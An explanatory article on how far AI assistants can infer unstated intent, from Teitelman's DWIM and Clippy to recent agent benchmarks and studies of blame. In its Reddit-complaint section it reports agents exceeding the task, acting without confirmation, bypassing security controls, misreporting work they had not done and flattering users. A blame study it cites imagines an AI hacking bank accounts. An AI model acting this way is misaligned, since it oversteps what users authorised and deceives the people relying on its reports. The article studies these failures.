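# What users can reasonably expect AI assistants to infer from a request

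## What a request leaves unsaid, and how software came to guess it

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in everyday language and answers them or carries them out. Current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it follow instructions and hold a conversation. An assistant that also takes actions for its user, such as editing files or sending email, is an agent. People leave a lot out when they ask a person or a program to do a job, so an agent has to fill the gaps. It may treat the words as the whole of what the user wants, which is literalism, or do something the user never authorised, which is overreach. How much a user can fairly expect depends partly on what was missing from the request and whether the agent could have found it.

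*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses the example instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The stated request (what the words ask for, in their ordinary sense) establishes the folder and the general aim, but not which files count as generated. A thumbnail that a program made on its own surely counts, but it's unclear whether a PDF that the user exported from a spreadsheet last month does. "Clean up" could mean moving files to the Trash, where in Pochampally's version the user can restore them for 30 days, deleting them permanently, or just sorting them into a subfolder. The instruction also leaves open whether the agent should show the user a list before it starts.

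A request like this is underspecified because it fits several actions, and the user would accept only some of them. The unstated intent is whatever the user wants but didn't say, or would want if they knew the relevant facts.

### Where the missing piece might be

People convey some of that intent through the conventions of conversation. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do". The reply literally describes only the person's workload, but everyone understands it as a no. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that people in conversation assume the speaker is cooperating, and so is saying things that are relevant and as informative as the occasion needs. A remark about work would be irrelevant to the invitation unless the speaker meant it as a reason to decline, so the listener infers the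 refusal. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

The Downloads request also implies something it doesn't state. The user wrote "generated files" rather than "files", which suggests that the agent should keep the holiday photos, since a user who didn't care about them would have had no reason to add "generated". Nothing in the literal wording forbids deleting them. Such inferences are regular but not automatic, as Hota and Jokinen point out, because the same words can support different meanings in different settings. If the user has just complained about a full disk, "clean up" more likely means deleting files. If they are about to share their screen with a client, tidying the folder would probably be enough.

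An assistant can also infer what a user wants from their history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or set of scored test tasks, built around requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The restaurant's name is in the record of past reservations, so an agent that asks for it wastes the user's time. But past habits don't always apply. In some tasks, a traveller who used to book window seats has lately been choosing the aisle, and the agent should follow the recent pattern. In others, the user explicitly asks for something out of character, such as a premium ride for a special trip, and the agent should follow the instruction.

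The agent can also learn from the environment, meaning whatever it can inspect while it works. It can open the Downloads folder, read the dates and file types, and check whether a script would produce the same files again tomorrow or whether a report elsewhere on the disk still uses one of the images. Users rarely mention such things and often don't know them. The agent can look without any effort from the user, so missing them is hard to excuse.

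Other details are known only to the user. Past reservations may show the usual restaurant, but not how many people are coming tomorrow or when. An agent that fills in "two people, 7 pm" because that was the last booking has made those details up, even if they happen to be right. It can get this information only by asking a clarifying question, one that seeks a missing fact or preference.

Sometimes even a skilled assistant can't infer what the user wants, because the user hasn't decided. In *History of Interlisp*, the computer scientist Warren Teitelman recalls running into this problem in 1965 as a doctoral student at MIT. He planned to write a program that could learn to play new games, but soon found that nobody could work out the design before writing the code. He had to run the program and see what it did before he knew what to change. Similarly, the owner of a Downloads folder may never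 have considered whether old exported invoices are clutter. If asked, they may invent an answer on the spot and take it back when they see the files. A list of candidate files to react to would probably serve them better.

Permission is different from these. An agent might know which files are generated, that a script can rebuild them all, and that the user wants the space back, and still not have the user's permission to erase them permanently. Pochampally treats permission as a separate reason to ask, one that can arise "even when every fact is known", and contrasts it with clarification. "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" is a clarifying question, while "May I permanently delete this file?" is a permission request, because the agent already knows how to take the action and is seeking approval for it. Better investigation could make only the first question unnecessary.

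Predicting that a user would say yes is different from having their permission. A neighbour who is certain, and correct, that you would lend them your car still shouldn't take it without asking. An action is permitted if it falls within the authorisation scope, the set of actions the user has allowed, either expressly or by clear implication. Working out what is implied still takes some inference. The user doesn't need to approve opening the folder, and "clean up" plausibly covers moving files to the Trash. Whether it covers permanent deletion is much more doubtful, and Pochampally's benchmark includes a pair of scenarios that differ only on that point.

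### Do What I Mean

Software that guesses what users mean is much older than language models. When Teitelman began programming in FORTRAN in 1960, the computer reported that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. Teitelman wondered why, if the computer could detect the misspelling, it didn't accept the correction and continue. He later built a facility that did so for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, while at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He called it DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Teitelman's own history dates DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968.

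*Automated programmering* (Teitelman, 1972) describes how DWIM worked. When Lisp encountered an undefined name, it called DWIM instead of stopping with an error. DWIM compared the name with a list of names that would make sense at that point, including functions the user had been working with. When a user typed DEFIN, DWIM changed it to DEFINE and displayed a short notice. In the same example, the user had written NN inside a function whose argument was N. DWIM guessed N, but it displayed the proposed correction and waited for approval because the change would alter the user's program, not just a line they had just typed. If the user didn't respond within a set interval, DWIM made the correction. The user could undo any correction afterwards.

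DWIM did all of this using the environment and the user's history, without information about what the program was for. Teitelman thought that any competent Lisp programmer looking over the user's shoulder could have fixed these slips without knowing the purpose of the work, so the computer could too.

Teitelman himself calls the feature "in some cases, reviled". Gabriel and Steele's *Evolution of Lisp* records that users of a rival dialect, MacLisp, complained, "rightly or wrongly", that DWIM fitted only Teitelman's own typing mistakes. They read the initials as "Do What Teitelman Means", and joked that their own system ran on "Don't Do What I Didn't Mean". If the complaint was fair, the program was relying on the wrong person's history. Users of the 1972 version could already tell the spelling corrector about their own habits, which suggests that Teitelman had seen the problem. Some wrong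 guesses had nothing to do with typing. Documentation for Interlisp, the later name of the system, warns that DWIM might take an unrecognised function called MY-FUNCTION for an attempt to subtract FUNCTION from MY, and rewrite the user's code to match.

The 1972 paper counts spelling corrections over 11 sessions but doesn't count how many were mistaken. In the *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, the developers report that the program "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", but they were describing their own work, and the loudest critics preferred a competing product. The developers also argue that wrong guesses matter little, because the user would have had to step in to fix the original error anyway and can undo a bad guess and make the repair themselves. They allowed for one exception, a guess that sets off something destructive before the user can interrupt, but said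 they had not yet seen this happen.

FOLDOC's *DWIM* entry includes a piece of hacker folklore from the Jargon File, a collection of programmers' slang. In the story, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The editor there marked backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name, so a colleague who wanted some disk space typed "delete *$" to remove them. There were no backup files. The program reported this, interpreted the command as "delete *", and began deleting everything on the disk. The colleague stopped it after about half a dozen files.

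The story may well have been embellished, but the mistake in it is instructive. Finding nothing to delete was a valid result of that command, but the program treated it as an error and guessed at a correction. That kind of guessing had been tolerable for typos, but here it determined what was deleted.

### The Office Assistant

Teitelman ended the 1972 paper by hoping that a later version of the program would represent the intent behind a request, so that users could be less specific and the program could take more initiative. That is far harder than correcting spelling. In 1993, Microsoft researchers took on a version of this problem with Lumière, a project to infer what people using office software were trying to do. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues began by checking whether human experts could infer this, as they report in *The Lumière Project* (2013, first published in 1998).

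Researchers gave people of varying skill a set of tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel and told them that an experimental help system would be watching. The advice actually came from an expert in another room, who could see the user's screen but had not been told the tasks. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, sometimes suddenly after a period of confusion, but they were typically unsure both of the goal and of whether help would be welcome. Bad advice led to more bad advice, because users took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which the expert then took as a sign that the guess had been right. With practice the experts became more cautious and began to phrase their advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...". The paper gives no counts, so these findings don't yield an error rate, but they do show that a skilled person who could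 see only the screen often couldn't tell what the user wanted.

The prototype turned the experts' clues into a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possible need and revises it as evidence comes in. A long pause, a search through several menus or an undone command changed the probabilities across about 40 kinds of problem, as did the words of any question the user typed. The prototype also estimated how likely the user was to want help, and offered it unasked only when that likelihood passed a threshold the user had set. In one demonstration, the user searches through several menus, selects the entire spreadsheet and stops, and a small window then appears with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

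The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in Office 97 was much simpler. It covered far more goals, up to thousands in each application, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a handful of recent actions. When a user typed a question, it ignored the context and recent actions. It also no longer estimated whether help was welcome. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team used fairly simple rules to bring up the character with tips, and that this plan worried the researchers when they heard of it. Publicity for the product still promised an assistant that anticipated users' needs, as Salon (1997) reported, while Horvitz played down what it could do.

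The paperclip character, Clippy, became a standing joke. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, on SIGCIS's site for historians of computing, calls it "nigh-universally mocked and scorned". The part that interrupted people did the least inferring, so Clippy's failure doesn't show that software shouldn't guess at intent. Horvitz had a stake in saying so, though, and the full prototype was never tested by the public. The experiment with the hidden experts gives reason to doubt that it would have done very well, since it had the same narrow view of the user as they did. Horvitz later worked out a rule for when software should act and when it should ask.

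### Control or delegation

In early 1997, as the Office Assistant was reaching its first customers, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences whether software should guess at all. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which users see the objects they work on, act on them by pointing, and can immediately undo each step. Maes wanted software agents that would know a user's habits and interests, take the initiative, and keep working while the user did something else.

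In the debate and in the written positions published as *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes argued that people have more to keep track of every year and that many of them have no training. Because direct manipulation requires a command for every step, she argued, people with too much to do have to delegate, so computers must become something they can delegate to. These premises still hold, but they show that people need delegates, not that good ones are available. Maes compared the software agent to a travel agent who buys tickets based on a client's known preferences, but a good travel agent also calls the client before buying a ticket that can't be returned.

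The scheme depended on inferring what users intended, and Shneiderman was "skeptical that user intentions are so easily determined". He thought people should pick what they want from a clear display, because they would get it more often and could take responsibility for the result. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) supports this view with demonstrations but no experiments. In one demonstration, a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases showed odd lines that the researchers first took for a bug, but that turned out to be a batch of drug arrests from one county on one day. Nobody could have asked an agent to find these arrests, because nobody knew they wanted to know about them until they saw them. When users haven't yet formed an intent, a good display is more useful than an agent that guesses well.

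It does need something that fits on a display. Maes objected that the web was too unstructured and changed too fast for anyone to lay it out that way, and the same objection can apply to smaller collections. Forty downloaded files work well as a sortable list, but going through ten thousand is a chore, which is presumably why the user asked for help.

During the debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with that camera, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the colleague didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman placed the responsibility on himself for failing to explain the camera, on the colleague who used it, and perhaps on the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning.

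### Language models

Neither DWIM nor the Office Assistant could infer much from the conventions of conversation, but language models can. Hota and Jokinen compared how several models and people interpreted indirect remarks, and found that the larger models' interpretations were closer to people's. For example, a capable model will treat "I don't know how to start this assignment" as a request for help, though it is literally a statement of fact. The researchers also found that people rated a model's replies as more relevant when it was instructed to attend to implied meaning, so models evidently don't always use this ability unprompted.

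The other change is that software now acts on its guess. The Office Assistant offered advice that the user could take or leave, while an agent books the table. To do that it needs a harness, the software around a language model that gives it tools, passes its commands to them and returns the results. The harness also limits what information the agent can use to infer unstated intent. Without access to past reservations, it can't work out which restaurant is the usual one, and without a way to ask the user, it has to guess the party size or give up.

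Ning and colleagues supplied both. Each agent could tap, type and swipe through 26 apps on a simulated iPhone. It had a record of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented owner, and could send questions to a second language model that played the owner and answered only what it was asked. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations, such as making a reservation at all, but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of the 130 tasks.

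Claude Opus 5 got 76.3% of the user-dependent choices right when the answer was in the history, but only 51.3% when only the user had it. The other six agents showed the same pattern, with wider gaps. Some of that gap comes from the design, because the task writers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, so that guessing would seldom work. Real users sometimes want the default, but they sometimes want a table for five, and an agent that doesn't ask will book the wrong one.

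## Why people expect software to know what they mean

A user who says "I expected it to book the right table" may mean that they predicted it would, or that it should have, whatever they predicted. They will be surprised if their prediction was wrong, and will blame the assistant or its maker if it fell short of what they think it should do.

A user's prediction of how well an agent will do can rise while their view of how well it ought to do stays the same, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent has booked dinner for the same user ten times and picked a suitable hour every time without asking. The user now predicts that the eleventh booking will be right too. If the agent then books 7 pm for a birthday dinner that the user wanted at 8 and never mentioned, the user is surprised, but may admit on reflection that the agent had no way of knowing. Now suppose that another agent keeps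 choosing the wrong restaurant, and its maker releases an update that lets it read past reservations. The user now thinks it ought to find the usual place but, after weeks of bad bookings, still predicts that it won't.

Most of the research is about what users predict an assistant will understand, rather than what they can reasonably expect it to understand. But the two are connected, because people who wrongly believe they made themselves clear will tend to think the assistant had no excuse for misunderstanding them.

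### How clear people think they are

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers can tell when a listener has understood them. In the set-up described by the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, 40 pairs of people, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speaker learned which meaning to convey and read the sentence aloud, and the listener guessed the meaning. The speaker immediately turned away, so that the listener's face gave no clue, and estimated whether the listener had understood. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that the researchers had told the speakers in advance that the sentences were ambiguous.

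Speakers thought the listener had understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. Most of their errors came from thinking they had been understood when they had not. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* reports that speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where listeners got the meaning wrong, and doubted it in only 12% of the cases where listeners got it right. Both Chicago accounts misstate the 46% as the share of times speakers felt understood but were wrong. The other figures put that share at about a quarter.

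Listeners were no help in catching the mistakes, since they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

Keysar and Henly then told 37 other people the intended meanings and played them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. The overhearers knew what each speaker meant too, so that knowledge alone can't explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar's explanation is that speaking takes mental effort, and that speakers give too much credit to the pauses and stresses they add to help the listener because they are aware of every one.

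Bystanders can also overestimate how clear a phrase is when they already know its intended meaning. *Illusion of Transparency* describes an earlier experiment by Keysar and Bly in which one group learned that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means that the future looks good, and another group learned that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that a listener who had never heard the phrase would guess the meaning they had just learned. Bystanders still seem to judge clarity better than speakers do.

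People also overestimate how well others can read their feelings and preferences. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, reported three sets of studies showing this effect. In one set, liars thought their lies were easier to detect than they were. The researchers suggest that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) found the same illusion among negotiators. One of their studies resembles delegating a task, because the negotiators were trying to convey some of their preferences. Although experienced, they overestimated how well their partners had understood those preferences.

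Someone who types "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" may be picturing particular thumbnails, so to them the words seem to describe those files well enough.

It is uncertain how far the findings apply to typed requests. Nobody appears to have repeated Keysar and Henly's experiment with people writing to a language model, and the effect could be smaller or larger there. It could be smaller because people who type can't overestimate how much their tone of voice conveys. The speakers in the experiment overestimated themselves more on sentences like the one about Angela, where intonation might help, than on sentences with a single ambiguous word, where it can't. People may also spell things out for software that they would leave unsaid to a friend. The effect could be larger because the speakers were warned that their sentences were ambiguous, while Keysar argues that people in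 ordinary conversation don't notice the ambiguity at all. The same is probably true of most requests to an assistant. Researchers could easily test this by giving people a result to aim for, having them write the request, asking whether the model's first attempt will be acceptable, and then showing them the attempt.

If the effect does carry over, it weakens the common complaint that a request was clear and a competent assistant would have understood it. The psychology gives good reason to doubt that the request was clear, because the user who wrote it is badly placed to judge. Someone who knew what the user wanted but didn't write the request would judge better. Even if the request was unclear, though, the complaint is fair if the agent could have opened the folder and found out what the user meant.

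### What a name promises

Users also form expectations from how companies describe a product. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) gives two examples from Microsoft, which introduced its chatbot Tay as an "AI that's got no chill" and marketed another, Xiaoice, as an "empathetic ear". Such metaphors can shape what people expect of nearly any AI system because they don't depend on what the system does.

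"Assistant" is a metaphor of the same kind, and it shapes what users think the software should do as well as what they predict it will do. Human assistants are supposed to remember what their employer told them last week and to check before doing anything drastic. A company that calls its product an assistant invites users to hold the product to those duties, even if its feature list mentions none of them.

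Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who used voice assistants and found that their expectations differed greatly from how the systems worked, including how intelligent they were and what they could do. They titled the paper *Like Having a Really Bad PA*. Calling software a bad PA (personal assistant) means that it falls short of what the job requires, and a user can hold it to that standard without predicting good service. Fourteen interviews can't show how common this attitude was, and the study was done years before voice assistants ran on large language models. The software is much better now, but people still compare it with a human in the same job.

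### Which mistakes people forgive

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) measured how well people expected an AI assistant to work, then tried to change those expectations. They built a copy of an Outlook inbox with a Scheduling Assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. Clicking a highlight offered a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. In pretests, people expected the assistant to work about 75% of the time. The researchers wanted it to fall short of people's expectations, so they set it to be right on only half of the emails.

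In the first experiment, participants tried a short demonstration and then saw one or more of three aids: a gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate, a table of example sentences with how the assistant classified each, and a slider for making it flag more or fewer emails. The results cover the 116 participants who passed an attention check. Those who saw the gauge put the assistant's accuracy at about 68% on average, compared with 79% among those who didn't. The gauge lowered people's estimates, but on average they were still well above the figure they had just read.

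The second experiment compared two kinds of mistake. Each of 325 participants dealt with 20 emails, helped by one of two versions of the assistant. One version raised eight false alarms and missed two real requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. Both got the remaining ten emails right. Participants put the accuracy of the version with more false alarms at about 71%, against 58% for the other, and were more willing to accept it, by 5.65 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer the version with fewer false alarms, which they describe as the general belief among practitioners.

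Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that how users react to a mistake depends on how much work it takes to recover from it. A user can ignore a wrong highlight in an email, but if the software misses a meeting request, the user has to read the email more carefully and enter the meeting by hand.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The accuracy scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meetings", and some participants may have taken those words literally and reported the share of real meetings that the assistant caught. That share was 71% (five of seven) in the version with more false alarms and 38% (five of 13) in the other. Going by these numbers, the group with fewer false alarms also had nearly twice as many real meetings to deal with, so it had more work as well as less help. The difference in acceptance is harder to attribute to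 the wording and does fit the researchers' account, but they never varied the difficulty of recovering from errors by itself.

The Scheduling Assistant only highlighted text, so its results don't show that users prefer an agent that does too much to one that does too little. If it had sent an invitation to everyone named in the email, its user would at least have had to apologize after a false alarm. Kocielnik and colleagues limit their advice to systems in which the user makes the final decision, and they mention an unsolicited purchase as an example of a consequence designers have to consider. By their explanation, users should prefer the agent that does too little once the software acts on its guess and the action is harder to undo than to do by hand.

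This experiment also tested the three aids and found a detectable benefit only among users of the version that missed more requests, which had disappointed people more. In that group, acceptance averaged 5.23 for people who had seen a single aid and 4.56 for people who had seen none. This is roughly what one would expect if satisfaction depends on the gap between what people predicted and what they got. The benefit appeared even though participants looked at the aids for only about 15 seconds on average.

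A company could see such warnings as an easy way to make users happier with a mediocre product. But whether a warning also lowers the standard users can fairly hold the product to seems to depend on what they can do with it. A user who reads "This assistant can't see your past reservations" knows to name the restaurant, and has less to complain about if they don't. If the warning is "This assistant is right half the time," the user can only check everything, which is the work they were hoping to hand over.

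### What users ask for afterwards

The Scheduling Assistant had one job, and both parties knew what counted as doing it. Most requests to a language model are more open. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates what people want from such requests. The researchers started from 4.8 million real conversations with chatbots and used a language model to extract the wishes that users revealed in their follow-up messages. The resulting benchmark, ExpectBench, has 12,000 requests and 34,876 wishes, about three per request.

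The benchmark measures unstated intent. Li and colleagues call these wishes expectations, but the word means something else here. A user who asks for a shorter draft may not have predicted a short one, and may not think the model was at fault for writing a long one.

The requests were long, averaging 366 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but they left a good deal unsaid. The researchers had six models answer the original requests and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they met the users' wishes. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 2.72. The researchers also asked the models to list, before seeing any follow-up, what the user would care about. With ten guesses per request, the best model anticipated only around 40% of the wishes. The models anticipated wishes about organisation and presentation better than wishes that depended on practical knowledge or the user's particular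 constraints.

All six models were old or small by 2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current assistant can do. The selection of conversations also lowers the scores, because the benchmark takes requests only from conversations in which the user came back to ask for more. This excludes people who were happy with the first answer.

The researchers' main example shows another problem with treating 100% as the target. A user pasted in a résumé and an advertisement for a teaching job and asked for a cover letter. Over seven follow-ups, the user first asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, and more personality and fun, then called the next draft "a bit too excited". The user then asked for a warmer opening and a mention of having just returned to America from China, and finally went back to an earlier version with a couple of changes.

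Li and colleagues write that the user had these detailed expectations in mind from the beginning, and the user may have had some of them. A good writer could have guessed that a cover letter should be short, and the résumé mentioned nine years in China. But somebody who asks for more fun, finds the result too much and returns to an earlier draft seems more likely to be working out what they want by reading drafts. Teitelman had the same experience with his program in 1965. No assistant can infer a preference that doesn't exist yet, so some of the missing 60% was impossible to infer. The benchmark doesn't separate those preferences from the ones a better model would have inferred.

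When Li and colleagues gave two of the smaller models an added component trained on other users' follow-ups, the models' average scores rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.37 and from 2.39 to 2.50. A model can learn from such data what people generally want, but not that this applicant would rather not mention the school's curriculum.

### Whether expectations are rising

People may expect more of assistants as assistants improve, but the figures offered as evidence are mostly about delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study built largely on Reddit complaints, cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025. The study attributes these figures to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 gives them for Claude.ai,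 its general chat service. The report counts conversations in which the user handed over a whole task instead of working through it with the model. In the next edition, based on data from November 2025, the balance on Claude.ai had moved part of the way back towards working together.

A change in the share of tasks delegated to Claude between August and November isn't good evidence that people came to expect less of it. That share depends on who is using the service, what they use it for and which features the company has just added, and any of these can change while expectations stay the same. It also depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes. A programmer may hand over a bug while predicting that the agent will probably fail, because writing the request takes a minute and discarding a bad fix takes less. Some users also approve an agent's steps out of habit, so letting it carry on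 isn't good evidence of confidence either.

Delegation is even weaker evidence about users' standards. People who hand over more work might become more demanding because more is at stake, or more forgiving because they have seen how often their own instructions were at fault, and the percentages are consistent with either.

More seems to depend on inference than before. Mittal and colleagues point out that an agent told to "fix a piece of code" has to decide how to interpret the instruction, which steps to take and what to report back. In a conversation, the user can correct a misreading before the next step, but an agent that works alone for an hour may build on it. So as people delegate more, they can be disappointed more often even if their expectations stay the same.

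To find out whether expectations are rising, researchers would have to ask similar groups of users the same questions over several years, with separate questions about what they think an assistant will do and what they think it should do. The 75% that Kocielnik and colleagues recorded in their pretests could serve as a baseline for what users think an assistant will do, if someone asked about the same task again with a current assistant. A baseline for what users think it should do is hard to find.

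## What users blame AI agents for, and when the blame is fair

To find out what people object to when an agent works for them, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI models and coding tools, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, such as editing files outside the folder the user had named or reporting work it hadn't done. They excluded complaints that the agent just wasn't capable enough to fix a bug. They read posts themselves, then had a language model search for types of failure they had missed. The resulting MANDATE taxonomy has 23 categories of failure in seven groups.

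A language model then sorted the whole collection and identified 6,623 failures across 4,367 posts. The researchers kept only the labels that had fairly high confidence. On 95 posts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures, so the collection probably contains more complaints than the model counted.

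The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere. Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0%, departing from the expected steps or an agreed plan 11.5%, and misreporting what the agent had done 10.3%. Some complaints were about how much an agent should do without asking. Expanding the task beyond the request accounted for 7.5%, taking a consequential step without confirmation for 4.2%, and asking when the agent should have gone ahead for 1.2%. Complaints that an agent did too much were more than nine times as common as complaints about needless questions.

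People post about what annoyed or alarmed them, and nobody counts the tasks that went fine, so these complaints don't show that agents do too much nine times as often as they ask too much. In July and August 2026, the researchers showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, each illustrating one category of failure, and asked whether it had ever happened to them. Each person judged five categories, so each category had 14 to 17 judges. Thirteen of 16 had met an agent that flattered or apologised too much, though this makes up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. Only one of 14 had seen an agent leak information, which makes up 2.5%. Across the 23 categories, how often people complained about a failure on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order). With so few judges per category, the survey ranking is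 rough, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. The answers also don't give a rate per task, because they record only whether a failure had ever happened to someone.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, though nobody tested whether they could actually catch them. They generally thought more serious failures were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Acting without confirmation and bypassing a security control were among the failures rated serious and hard to notice. Part of this pattern may come from who did the rating, because people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining it. Categories that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to be rated more serious and harder to notice.

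If the pattern holds, the nine-to-one ratio could be too high or too low. Users always notice a needless question, because the agent stops and waits for them, but they rated it 1.9 out of 5 for severity and may not bother to post about it. They have more reason to post about an agent that acts without confirmation, but only if they notice. The taxonomy also has no separate category for literalism. Complaints that an agent followed the literal wording and missed the point could fall under several headings, so the counts can't show whether literalism or overreach bothers people more.

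### Whom people blame

Mittal and colleagues instructed their classifier to consider only the agent's behaviour, so the counts don't measure whether the people posting also blamed themselves. When participants in the follow-up described what they would change after a failure they had experienced, they most often proposed changing their instructions to the agent (36% of the longer-term changes). One participant, whose agent had made changes beyond the task, began spelling out the limits of each task and checking every change before saving it. Such a change isn't an admission of fault, since someone whose restaurant bill was wrong may also start checking bills without thinking the mistake was theirs.

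*Are Computers Scapegoats* (Moon and Nass, 1998) reports an experiment in which 80 people worked with computers. It varied how much control each person had and whether the computer's "personality" resembled their own. When the result was bad, people whose computer resembled them blamed it less and themselves more. People with more control gave themselves more of the credit or blame for the result. Delegating a task means giving up control over how it gets done, so this evidence suggests that people will blame themselves less when an agent gets it wrong.

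Two later experiments fit that prediction. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019) found that people blamed themselves less after a computer's bad suggestion than after a person's, though the researchers call the work preliminary and found no significant difference in related emotions. *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) found that people who had help from generative AI felt less ownership of the work, and therefore less responsibility for it.

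Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful means. In their first experiment, 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to generate money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In one version of a second experiment, the user told the system to hack the accounts, and participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

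But they held the AI and the human to different standards. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to generate money and the person decided to hack the accounts, the AI got only about 26 for giving the instruction, compared with 50 for a human who gave the same instruction to an AI.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. In four experiments, people judged a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. They assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human member themselves. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does.

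The two sets of results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado stated that the AI had picked the illegal method, while Nyilasy and colleagues left it unclear who had caused the mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues also compared humans with AI teammates to humans with human teammates, so their result doesn't mean that people blamed the human more than the AI.

Courts can't assign fault to an AI, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't bear fault and asked for a new division among the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, part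 of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Some of that is arithmetic, since everyone's share grows when one party is removed. Even allowing for this, the user or the victim came out worse in 27% of the cases.

The mock jurors also said whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. When they answered yes to more of these questions for one party than for another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. Their answers were much worse at predicting when two parties would get similar shares.

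### A test for fair blame

People can agree on whom to blame and still be unfair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a review of research on misunderstanding, describes a tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation. An incomplete message then looks like carelessness. Judging blame fairly requires considering what each party could have done in their situation.

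Under one test of fair blame, a party is at fault for a misunderstanding if it could have prevented it with reasonable effort, given the information it had. Blaming a party implies that it should have acted differently, but no one can be expected to do something they couldn't do or had no way of knowing they needed to do. Nor should anyone be expected to take a precaution that is more trouble than it is worth, which roughly means more than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. So blaming a party is unfair if it couldn't have prevented the misunderstanding with reasonable effort.

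It is fair to blame a user or an agent for a misunderstanding only if that party owed the other some effort to prevent it. A stranger at the next table who hears you order the wrong dish could easily correct you, but isn't to blame for keeping quiet. An agent that accepts a task owes its user some effort to understand it, and a user who wants the task done owes the agent a fair description. Either one is therefore at fault if they knew enough to prevent the misunderstanding and could easily have done so. Sometimes both are at fault, and sometimes neither is.

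A rival rule would hold the user responsible for any ambiguity because the user chose the words, but it suits contracts better than requests to an assistant. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced by Trans-Lex, has a similar rule, which generally favors the reasonable meaning that goes against whoever supplied the words. Someone typing one line to an assistant isn't drafting a contract, and the agent can ask what the line means before acting. The contract rule also applies only to reasonable meanings, so it wouldn't excuse an agent that reached an unreasonable one by failing to look at the files.

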